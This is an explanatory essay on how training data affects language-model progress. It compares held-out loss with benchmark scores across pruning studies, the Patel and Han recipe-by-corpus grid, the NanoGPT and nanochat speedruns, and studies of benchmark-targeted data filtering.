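Researchers need both the held-out loss and the task scores of the same models to test whether the loss can identify the better corpus. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) recorded both in *Perplexed by Perplexity*. They also used perplexity to choose the training documents, which is separate from using it to judge the finished model.

"Perplexed by Perplexity" trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on a random sample of a corpus, measured its perplexity on each remaining document, and discarded half of those documents. It did this for the Pile, which combines 22 kinds of text, and for Dolma, which is mostly web pages. Keeping the documents with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, and keeping those in the middle worked best for Dolma. The paper then trained larger models on the full and pruned corpora, using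 the same number of tokens for each. The table gives the results for models with a billion parameters. The test text is a held-out sample of the unpruned corpus, and the task score is an average over 33 tasks in five categories, adjusted for guessing.

| Training text | Test perplexity | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, full | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, pruned | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, full | 13.53 | 13.84 |
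| Dolma, pruned | 14.33 | 15.35 |

In both cases, the model with the higher perplexity did better on the tasks. Loss per token rose by 0.08 nats for the Pile and 0.06 for Dolma. In a loss-based study, pruning the Pile would count as a setback of more than nine months, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of yearly progress.

The test text puts the pruned models at a disadvantage, because about half of it resembles the documents that Ankner and colleagues removed. The experiment therefore shows that loss on the original corpus can mislead, but a different test text might have ranked the models correctly.

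Ankner and colleagues also measured how much sooner models trained on pruned data reached the final score of those trained on unpruned data. At 1 billion parameters, pruning reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 1.31 for the Pile and 1.29 for Dolma. At 3 billion parameters, the factors were 1.45 and 1.14. Each step takes the same compute, so these are compute-equivalent gains, although they leave out the compute used for pruning. Training the reference model takes an eighth as much compute as training a billion-parameter model, but developers can reuse its selections.

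A calculation in the opposite direction gives higher figures. Ankner and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models for five times as long. Interpolating between their results implies that a model trained on the full Pile would need about 2.5 times as many tokens to match the pruned model's score from the shorter run, and a model trained on the full Dolma about 1.8 times as many. The other estimates are lower partly because they use models that are part-way through training. The schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end, which usually improves a model noticeably, so an unfinished run looks worse than a complete run of the same length. The calculation with longer runs overstates the benefit of pruning, because it adds tokens without making the model larger.

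The task average also hides a decline on symbolic problems, which include arithmetic and logic. Scores on these problems fell in all four comparisons, while scores for world knowledge and common sense rose in all four. The largest fall was from 4.88 to 2.91, for the 3-billion-parameter models trained on the Pile. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics might reasonably have kept the full corpus. A task average depends on which tasks it includes, just as held-out loss depends on the test text.

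The benefit of pruning also depends on how much text is available. If there is too little text for the training budget, a developer who discards half of the corpus has to repeat the rest twice as often. Ankner and colleagues found that pruning still helped with budgets of up to two passes through the original corpus, or four through the pruned one, but not with larger budgets.

### Judging a corpus by its loss

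Earlier work on pruning relied more heavily on loss. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of choosing documents from a snapshot of Common Crawl. They judged the results largely by perplexity on held-out text that came from the same snapshot and had passed through the same initial filters. They also fine-tuned some of the models on six language-understanding tasks.

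The best method kept the documents with middling perplexity under a reference model of 52 billion parameters. Keeping the middle half lowered the test perplexity of models with 124 million parameters by 0.97 per cent, and keeping the middle 30 per cent lowered it by 0.80 per cent. Pruning therefore does not always raise the loss on the original text. But a researcher who judged corpora by this loss would have rejected both of Ankner and colleagues' pruned corpora, which raised perplexity by 6 to 9 per cent. Ankner and colleagues concluded that a small model can select data for a much larger one, which earlier studies of perplexity-based pruning had not observed. They say the difference in metrics allowed them to reach this conclusion.

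Testing on text from outside the corpus can lead to a different conclusion. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) trained models with 125 million parameters on a sample of C4 and tested them on the One Billion Words corpus, which consists of news. Pruning 10 per cent of the training text with the paper's method lowered perplexity from 90.2 to 83.5, and pruning 40 per cent lowered it to 84.0, while removing 40 per cent at random raised it to 93.7. Held-out loss showed a large benefit from pruning in this case. Because the news articles did not come from the pruned corpus, the test did not penalise a model for failing to predict the discarded documents.

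### How the corpus changes the relation between loss and task performance

These conflicting results make more sense if the relation between loss and task performance depends on the corpus. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how one kind of loss predicts another, using corpora that ranged from all code to no code. For a given corpus, they found a simple relation between a model's training loss and its loss on other text, including the text of tasks. The relation is a shifted power law, which means a power law that holds after subtracting a constant from each loss:

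$$T - E_T = K\,(L - E)^{\kappa}.$$

Here $T$ is the loss on the task, $L$ is the loss on ordinary text, $E_T$ and $E$ are the constants, and $K$ and $\kappa$ determine how improvement on one loss carries over to the other. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits the same type of curve and reports that the choice of pretraining data affects the curves more than any other factor it tested.

If the corpus changes $K$, a loss-based ablation misses part of its benefit. Suppose the experimenter measures $L$ on the same held-out text for both corpora, and $L - E = a\,C^{-\alpha}$, as in the scaling laws above. The old corpus has the constants $a_{\text{old}}$ and $K_{\text{old}}$, the new one has $a_{\text{new}}$ and $K_{\text{new}}$, and everything else is equal. Setting the two task losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

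$$\text{gain on the task} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}}_{\text{gain on held-out loss}} \times \left(\frac{K_{\text{old}}}{K_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/(\alpha\kappa)}.$$

A loss-based ablation measures only the factor with the brace. The other factor is how much better the model does on the task than expected from its held-out loss. Take $\alpha = 0.093$, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern Transformer, and $\kappa = 1$. Suppose the new corpus raises $a$ by 5 per cent and lowers $K$ by 15 per cent. The gain on held-out loss is then 0.59, so the new corpus seems to require about 70 per cent more compute. But the factor for $K$ is 5.7, so the gain on the task is 3.4. The results for the pruned Pile and Dolma follow this pattern, with worse loss on ordinary text but better performance on tasks.

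With a fixed corpus, $K$ cancels and the two gains are equal. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), perplexity then corresponds to capability across a wide variety of tasks. When the mixture of training data is the same, models with the same loss have a similar range of task scores, even if they differ in size, amount of training text or architecture. This supports using loss to compare architectures and optimizers, but not to compare training corpora. Gundlach and colleagues used C4 as the training corpus throughout, so their ranking of the components would probably be similar if they had scored tasks.

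Even with a fixed corpus, capability does not always improve steadily as the loss falls, as *Small-Scale Experiments* notes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. A smooth formula like the one above can therefore show how loss-based ablations can go wrong, but it is a poor basis for calculating the gain on any particular benchmark.

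### Choosing a corpus from small runs

If loss can mislead, developers need another way to compare corpora without training a full-sized model on each. One option is to score small models on tasks and assume that the ranking will hold at larger scales. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on ten curation methods. Results for models with 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 with those for 1.4 billion and 0.98 with those for 2.8 billion. The methods differed considerably in quality, so these correlations do not show that small runs can separate two good corpora.

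*DataDecide* (2025) examines this problem more systematically, with models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. It measures how often each prediction method, applied to small models, identified the corpus that gave better results at the largest size. Predicting the better corpus took much less compute for MMLU and the ARC science questions than for HellaSwag. For SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the better corpus was hard to predict at every scale.

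How a task is scored also affects how early a difference appears. When Li and colleagues scored only the letters of the answers, all their billion-parameter models got about 25 per cent on MMLU, so the scores did not reveal differences between corpora. When they used the probability of the complete answers, models of this size scored above chance. The advantage reversed for larger models, with Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scoring between 43 and 44 per cent by complete answers but between 56 and 62 per cent by letters. A measure that works well for choosing data in small runs may therefore be too insensitive to show how much the data helps in larger ones.

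### Evidence that loss tracks benchmark scores

The strongest evidence for relying on loss comes from comparisons of released models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured, in bits per character, how well models from different developers predicted texts selected for each of three areas, which were knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. In each area, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. For each of three programming benchmarks, the correlation between bits per character and score was between −0.9 and −1.

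These models differed in size, tokenizer and training data. If a better corpus regularly improved task scores without improving predictions, the models should have been scattered more widely around the line. This result is a serious objection to the claim that loss doesn't reflect most of the benefit of better data.

The strong correlation between bits per character and benchmark averages across released models is compatible with the pruning experiments for two reasons. The first is that released models differ enormously in overall strength, and a strong model tends to do well at both prediction and tasks. If benchmark averages had a standard deviation of 15 points across the models and a correlation of −0.95 with bits per character, scores would still vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. This is larger than either difference that Ankner and colleagues found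 between full and pruned corpora at a billion parameters, and not much smaller than the 6.8-point difference between C4 and DCLM-Baseline in the larger controlled runs. Differences in model size inflated the correlation in Tao and colleagues' vocabulary study in the same way.

The other reason is the test text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* uses text that matches each area, such as code for programming. Ankner and colleagues used a sample of the original corpus, including the kinds of documents they had removed. A corpus that improves a model's programming should usually lower its loss on code, even if the loss on advertisements and forum posts rises. In the formula above, $K$ varies less between corpora when the test text resembles the task, so the gain on loss comes closer to the gain on the task. The evidence on data therefore counts mainly against particular test texts,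 such as Wikipedia or an unfiltered crawl. But to choose a better one, an experimenter has to decide in advance which abilities matter.

The relation may not be equally strong in every area. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions the result for code because code follows strict formal rules and expresses abstractions differently from ordinary language. In the tests with Clara Meister's tokenizers, loss on code was only weakly related to programming scores, but the models tested differed much less in overall strength than released models do.

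## Experiments that retrain past recipes on past corpora

Data ablations show that one corpus can beat another, but measuring how much data has contributed over several years requires varying the model recipe too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggested that most of the progress usually credited to algorithms might come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an article on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, tested this idea by training models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora.

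### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 pair is GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 pair is the Ultra-FineWeb corpus and the recipe of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipes in between include those of GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX, and the corpora include the Pile.

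Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. At each budget they varied network size and chose the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the training corpus. Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different corpora, so they compared those models on OLMES, a collection of ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens.

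To calculate a gain, they took the score the older recipe or corpus reached at a given compute budget and found the least compute the newer one needed to match it. The table gives the gains at $10^{19}$ operations. The intervals cover one standard deviation either way, and the joint gain over six years is the yearly rate compounded.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Interval per year |
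|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57 |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65 |

The new corpus therefore saved about three times as much compute as the new recipe. An ablation study that kept the corpus fixed would have found the recipe's 3.7× gain but missed the larger gain from the corpus. This is the most direct evidence that such studies leave out much of what has improved benchmark scores.

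The recipe's gain is the less certain of the two. A recipe performs badly with the wrong learning rate (the size of the updates during training), and Patel and Han were able to tune little else. For every recipe except OLMo 2, they searched for good rates at a few model sizes and fitted a formula to the results. OLMo 2's developers had already published suitable values for small models. Patel and Han expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than the intervals indicate.

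### Why the two gains do not multiply

If the gains were independent, a developer who adopted both the new corpus and the new recipe would need about 44 times less compute (12.0 × 3.7). The joint measurement gives only 15×. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even the low ends of the separate intervals compound to a product of 26×, while the high end of the joint interval compounds to 20×.

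Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on a grid of all 49 combinations, each trained once with about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They fitted the OLMES scores with a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{recipe effect} + \text{corpus effect}.$$

This formula accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the scores ($R^2 = 0.88$), which leaves 12 per cent for noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus. But an additive formula can fit the scores well even if the combined compute gain is far smaller than the product of the separate gains, as the following example with invented scores shows.

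| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 46 |
| New recipe | 43 | 47 |

The best additive fit misses each of these scores by only half a point and accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. But the new recipe adds 3 points on the old corpus and only 1 on the new one. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 6 points, the new corpus alone is equivalent to 10 times the compute, the new recipe alone to 3.2 times, and the two together to about 15 times, which is less than half the product of the separate gains. The additive fit is still close because the corpus has a large effect with either recipe, and that effect accounts for most of the variance.

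Scale could produce the same shortfall. The 2025 recipe and corpus together match the 2019 pair's score with about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a fifteenth of the compute. If a recipe's advantage grows with compute, it will be smaller in that short run than at $10^{19}$ operations. Patel and Han suspect that some of the newer recipes contain components that help more at larger scale, such as the normalisation steps that keep OLMo 2 stable.

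Because of the shortfall, data's share of the joint gain also depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, a developer who changes the corpus first gains 12× and then only 1.25× from the recipe, while one who changes the recipe first gains 3.7× and then about 4× from the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, data contributes 92 per cent of the joint gain when the corpus changes first and 52 per cent when the recipe does. Data contributes more than the recipe in both cases, but the second split is much closer to even than the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 suggests.

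### The Pile and GPT-NeoX

The Pile scored much lower than OpenWebText, even though it is newer. Patel and Han think that little of what a model learns from the Pile's scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and patents carries over to multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have scored higher than OpenWebText on a programming test. The 12× figure therefore measures how much better corpora have become for questions like those in OLMES, which cover a narrow range of abilities.

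The Pile's size also gave it no advantage in these runs. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ operations uses roughly 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough to supply them without repeating any text. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, which would have to repeat OpenWebText many times.

The GPT-NeoX recipe scored above the GPT-2 recipe at the four smaller budgets but below it at $10^{19}$ operations. On held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, however, the GPT-NeoX recipe had the lower loss. Patel and Han suggest that noise in the OLMES scores may explain the reversal. That is plausible, since they had to extrapolate to estimate the gains for GPT-NeoX and the Pile. It also shows a drawback of switching to benchmarks, because a benchmark average can obscure small improvements that loss can detect when both recipes use the same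 corpus.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how large a corpus's advantage appears. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a set of notes from the development of an open model, examines billion-parameter models trained on an older data mix and on one similar to DataComp-LM's. OLMES-based scores were apparently much less sensitive to the change in data than scores on DataComp-LM's core tasks. OLMES scores may also rise more slowly with compute, so their lower sensitivity does not imply that OLMES understates the compute gain. But a smaller difference in scores is harder to distinguish from chance.

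### Why the joint rate is below 3× a year

The loss-based trend of Ho and colleagues implies that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about 3× a year, compared with the benchmark-based rate of 1.57× in these runs. If loss fails to reflect most of the benefit of better data, one might expect the benchmark-based rate to be higher.

Patel and Han give several reasons for the difference. Their runs are too small and their context too short to show improvements that matter mainly in larger models or with longer documents. They did not vary the tokenizer. They chose a representative recipe and corpus for each year, which may not have been the best available, and they scored the models on OLMES instead of perplexity. They add that their method gives no credit for innovations that make a finished model cheaper to run, such as a memory-saving design in Llama 3.

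Savings at inference cannot explain the gap, because the loss-based estimate also counts only training compute. Tokenizers probably explain little of it, since the experiments on English text found small gains after GPT-2. Scale could matter a great deal, and so could the period, because the trend of Ho and colleagues starts in 2012 and includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whereas every recipe in the grid uses a Transformer.

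The estimates may not conflict, because a rate of 1.57× a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval of 2 to 22 months. The grid supports the conclusion that experiments that keep the corpus fixed miss at least half of the improvement in OLMES scores at this scale, but it does not show that a loss-based trend understates total progress.

### A contest with fixed data

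Two public contests provide a further comparison, because one fixes the training data and the other does not. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. A replication of GPT-2's smallest version reached that loss in 45 minutes. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants may change the network, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of tokens used for training or testing. They must also submit enough repeated runs to show that the average loss reaches the target.

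According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified the records with help from an AI model and attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. The first 20 records mostly brought the recipe up to date with published research.

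In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach had an AI model assign each record to one category of change and checked a sample of its answers. Changes to the network's architecture, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, contributed most. He also estimated how many operations each record needed, and found that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing less computation. Using the chips more efficiently contributed only a factor of about 1.1, partly because the starting code was already highly optimised.

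A better recipe can also reduce the amount of text a model needs. By early 2025, contestants were reaching the target with 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in the original replication. This gain came from the recipe, since the text had not improved, but an observer who saw only the token counts could easily have credited better data.

Gundlach estimates that the speedrun corresponds to a gain of 1.61× a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, treating the starting point as equivalent to GPT-2's methods. The contest itself lasted less than two years, and measured over that time the yearly gain would be more than 6×. The longer period makes sense if the early records came mainly from improvements that other researchers had made since 2019, but it is less suitable for the later records, because METR classifies a third of them as inventions.

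Even spread over seven years, the rate is higher than the 1.24× that Patel and Han found for recipes. The contestants tuned everything for one network size and one loss target, whereas developers designed the recipes in the grid for general use. Gundlach warns that some of the contest's innovations may work only at a particular scale.

Tests on larger models suggest that many of the innovations carry over. In January 2025, when the record for the small model stood at 2.99 minutes, Jordan applied the accumulated changes to a model with about 350 million parameters. The changes cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12× speedup, compared with 15× for the small model. An earlier version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233 instead of $576. Changes that contestants had selected for their effect on loss therefore also reduced the cost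 of reaching a benchmark score.

Four days after the record reached 2.99 minutes, another contestant finished in 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, a modest speed-up of about 8 per cent. The new tokenizer had a vocabulary just over half the size but still averaged as many bytes per token, which reduced the computation spent on the vocabulary. Jordan and colleagues list the run as notable but outside the rules, because it changed the tokens. The official record therefore leaves out the tokenizer's gain. The loss metric did not require this exclusion, since the organisers define the target as a minimum probability for a fixed stretch of text, and that definition can apply to any tokenizer.

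Patel and Han's method would probably have missed such a gain even if they had varied the tokenizer. They calculate compute as $6ND$ and leave the vocabulary's parameters out of $N$, so halving the vocabulary does not reduce the compute they count.

### A contest with a benchmark target

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy started a similar contest with *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), his software for training small language models. Contestants try to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, the main metric in DataComp-LM, rather than reach a target loss. The largest version of GPT-2 scores 25.65. Contestants may change the corpus, and doing so gave the largest improvement among the first five records.

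| Record | Hours | Main change | Speed-up over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | starting point | |
| 2 | 2.91 | lower-precision arithmetic | 1.04× |
| 3 | 2.76 | larger batches | 1.05× |
| 4 | 2.02 | ClimbMix replaces FineWeb-Edu | 1.37× |
| 5 | 1.80 | recipe changes found by an AI agent | 1.12× |

Adopting ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia, accounts for about 60 per cent of the improvement from the first record to the fifth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Many of the speedrun's innovations were already in the starting recipe, so this doesn't mean that data mattered more than recipes in the longer run.

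The speed-up is also uncertain. Besides changing the corpus, the fourth record used a shallower network than the third and trained it on more tokens per parameter. nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes report seven identical runs for the fourth record, with scores from 25.1 to 26.8. Three missed the target, and the average score beat it by less than a tenth of a point. If compute raises the score as fast as it did for the C4 models of Li and colleagues, the typical variation between these runs is equivalent to a change of about 15 per cent in compute.

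Newer or better-known corpora sometimes made results worse, as Karpathy had found with FineWeb, DataComp-LM's corpus and the one used for Olmo. The DataComp-LM result is surprising because Li and colleagues found that their corpus scored well above FineWeb-Edu on the same measure. But their models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with more than a hundred times as much compute as Karpathy's. The ranking of two corpora may depend on scale or on the training recipe.

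ClimbMix may owe some of its success to the kind of test used to evaluate it. According to NVIDIA's *CLIMB*, the developers chose the proportions of different kinds of text to maximise scores on validation questions from three benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA and the easier ARC questions. They report that the gains carried over to their other tasks, but those tasks may still have more in common with the three benchmarks than with most uses of a language model.

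When nanochat switched to ClimbMix, its validation loss fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte, but the held-out text changed with the corpus, and according to the notes the two figures should not be compared. The speedrun's rules would not have allowed the new corpus. If the organisers had allowed it and kept FineWeb as the test text, a model trained on ClimbMix would have been scored on how well it predicted pages from a different corpus.

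The fourth and fifth records used the same corpus, so their losses are comparable. The losses were almost identical, at 0.7185 and 0.7181 bits per byte, but the average CORE score rose from 25.7 to 26.9, a gain that would otherwise have taken roughly a third more compute at the same assumed rate. Loss may therefore understate some improvements to recipes as well as improvements to data. The comparison is not conclusive because, according to the notes, changing only the order of the training text can also raise the score.

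The nanochat target gives another rough estimate of total progress. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that matching GPT-2 cost 600 times less in early 2026 than in 2019, which means the cost fell about 2.5× a year. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by that factor leaves about 55×, or 1.8× a year, for better algorithms, software and data together. This is closer to Patel and Han's joint 1.57× than to the loss-based 3×, although it also includes savings from using the chips more efficiently.

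### Whether data gains shrink in larger models

The grid's largest runs used a thousandth of the $10^{22}$ operations that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a leading model in 2023, so its ratio of data gains to recipe gains may not hold for leading models. Patel and Han themselves suspect that cleaner data helps less as scale increases. A small network has little capacity, so it performs worse if some of that capacity goes to fitting poor text, but a large one may be able to learn from the good documents despite the bad ones.

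Large runs also need more text. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 billion tokens and a strict filter keeps 100 billion of them, each as useful for training as three unfiltered tokens. Suppose too that the first four passes through a text are equally useful and later passes add nothing. One pass through the filtered text then matches 300 billion unfiltered tokens, a threefold gain. But no number of passes can make it match more than 1,200 billion. A developer with enough compute to train on 2,000 billion tokens would do better to train on the whole crawl twice.

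Patel and Han think leading developers are close to this situation, because they train their models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A model with a hundred times the recommended number of tokens per parameter trains on ten times as much text with the same compute. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, pruning likewise stopped helping once the models had to train on the same pruned text too many times.

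However, measurements at different scales do not show a consistent decline. The table lists gains from the experiments above and from comparisons Gundlach made using Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. The compute listed is for the run on the older corpus, and some figures are rough conversions.

| Older and newer corpus | Compute | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, Ultra-FineWeb (Patel and Han) | $1 \times 10^{19}$ | OLMES | 12 |
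| FineWeb-Edu, ClimbMix (nanochat) | about $4 \times 10^{19}$ | CORE | 1.4 |
| WebText, FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 Small (Gundlach) | $7 \times 10^{19}$ | HellaSwag | about 10 |
| C4, DCLM-Baseline (Li and colleagues) | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | CORE | about 3 |
| WebText, FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 XL (Gundlach) | $9 \times 10^{20}$ | HellaSwag | 3–4 |
| C4, DCLM-Baseline (Li and colleagues) | $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ | CORE | 4.3 |

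Only comparisons of the same two corpora at different scales can isolate the effect of scale, and the two available pairs gave opposite results. DCLM-Baseline's gain over C4 grew with compute, while FineWeb-Edu's gain over WebText, GPT-2's original corpus, shrank. Ankner and colleagues similarly found that, between 1 and 3 billion parameters, the benefit of pruning grew for the Pile but shrank for Dolma.

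Gundlach's comparison reflects how OpenAI trained GPT-2 as well as the quality of the text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on WebText for ten or more passes, and it trained the smallest version on far more text than was efficient for its size. If OpenAI had trained for one pass on a larger corpus of the same quality, much of the gain from FineWeb-Edu would have disappeared. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed corpus size, saved a factor of 2 to 4. Repetition can't explain Patel and Han's 12×, because the runs with the recommended amount of text hardly repeated OpenWebText. Their higher figure may reflect the smaller models, the newer corpus or the different benchmarks.

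Gundlach also describes a more complicated pattern in the training curves published for FineWeb. Better data saves a lot of training at first, then a roughly constant number of tokens, and later the advantage grows again. While the saving is constant, the relative gain shrinks as runs get longer. If the better corpus saves 5 billion tokens, the gain is a factor of 2 for a run that would otherwise need 10 billion, but 1.05 for one that would need 100 billion. Two measurements could therefore suggest a rising or a falling trend, depending on where on the curve they were taken.

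The gain from a larger corpus grows with compute, while the gain from a cleaner one shrinks. At $10^{22}$ operations, a model trained according to the Chinchilla rule needs about 180 billion tokens, or about 20 passes through OpenWebText, so any modern web corpus would have a large advantage simply because it contains more text. The total gain from data since 2019 could therefore be larger than 12× for leading models, even if filtering helps them less.

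Recipes may also be worth more at scale than in the grid. Patel and Han argue that much architecture research has been valuable mainly because it let developers train larger networks without training becoming unstable or running out of memory. Gundlach makes the same point about techniques that move data between chips more efficiently. Experiments with small networks cannot detect this benefit.

Patel and Han propose repeating the experiment at larger scales to find out which effect dominates. Repeating it with the same corpora would still miss part of what data contributes, because most of those corpora are selections from Common Crawl. Leading developers also train on synthetic text and can pay experts to write new material, and the experiment tests neither.

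## How benchmark scores can overstate the gain

Patel and Han measured their 12× gain from better corpora in benchmark scores, and corpus developers look at such scores when deciding which text to keep. If a new corpus raises the scores without making models much better at anything else, a benchmark-based estimate overstates what data has contributed. One guess, from Epoch AI's newsletter, is that tuning to benchmarks inflates estimates of software progress only modestly, because models generalise to some extent. Experiments show that the size of the problem depends heavily on the test.

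### Filters that select text like the test

A curator who tries many filters and keeps the one with the best scores is fitting the corpus to the benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark validity, warns that such selection leads to overfitting even when developers act in good faith. DataComp-LM used this kind of search to choose the examples of good text for its classifier.

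In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple deliberately fitted the training data to benchmarks. They took practice questions from ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the ARC science questions, and ranked 10 million web documents by similarity to each question. They then trained a classifier to recognise documents that ranked near the top for at least one question, and used it to keep the best-scoring 10 per cent of the text in a whole crawl. They built another filter in the same way from 39 other benchmarks. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same crawl.

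| Filter | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DataComp-LM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

In separate runs at many sizes, the filter aimed at the ten benchmarks had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 over DataComp-LM's filter on those ten. On the 39 others, models trained on its data scored 2 points lower than models trained on DataComp-LM's with the same compute, so its gain there was below 1. Leaked test questions do not explain its success on the ten. Aiming the filter at the real test questions instead of the practice ones changed the average by only 0.1 points, and deleting documents that overlapped with the tests changed it by 0.2.

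Filters aimed at a single benchmark had even narrower effects. In shorter runs, a filter aimed at HellaSwag produced the best HellaSwag score, 61.5, but only 28.7 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25. A filter aimed at MMLU raised MMLU to 53.0 and left HellaSwag at 50.8.

However, text chosen for one set of tests can also help with others. The filter aimed at the 39 benchmarks raised the average on the ten from 63.3 without a filter to 65.0, about half of the improvement from aiming at the ten directly. Aiming at five benchmarks instead of one did not help with the ten, but adding more after that steadily did, so variety seems to matter. A corpus tuned to a wide range of tests may therefore be better in general, but the experiment can't show whether the improvement extends to work unlike any benchmark, such as a long conversation.

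The average also hides large differences between tasks. On a different crawl, the filter aimed at the ten beat unfiltered text by 10.4 on the easier ARC questions but by only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. Changing the mix of questions could therefore alter an estimate of data's contribution severalfold. This matters for Patel and Han's 12× figure, which comes from a single collection of benchmarks.

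### Practice with the test format

A model can also gain points by learning how a test works. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text and choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it cheating, since the model never sees the test questions, but it makes models hard to compare if some were trained this way more than others.

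They examined 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. To compare models from before and after November 2023 at equal compute, they fitted

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, $C$ is pretraining compute and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

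Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The newer models had also raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute, but that improvement was only about a sixth as large after fine-tuning.

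Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, those models' scores rose by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. The researchers also tested the effect of question format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer's full text, and in that format newer and older models were nearly level. When the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU itself, scoring the full text of the answers reduced their lead to 0.8 points. Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore seems to come from being better at choosing a lettered option rather than from knowing more.

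The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 worked problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format of the test. A developer who puts such problems into the pretraining corpus has made a better corpus, at least for people who want help with mathematics, and the adjustment removes this benefit from the comparison by giving every model the same problems. The result does show that fine-tuning can add the benefit later with very little compute compared with pretraining.

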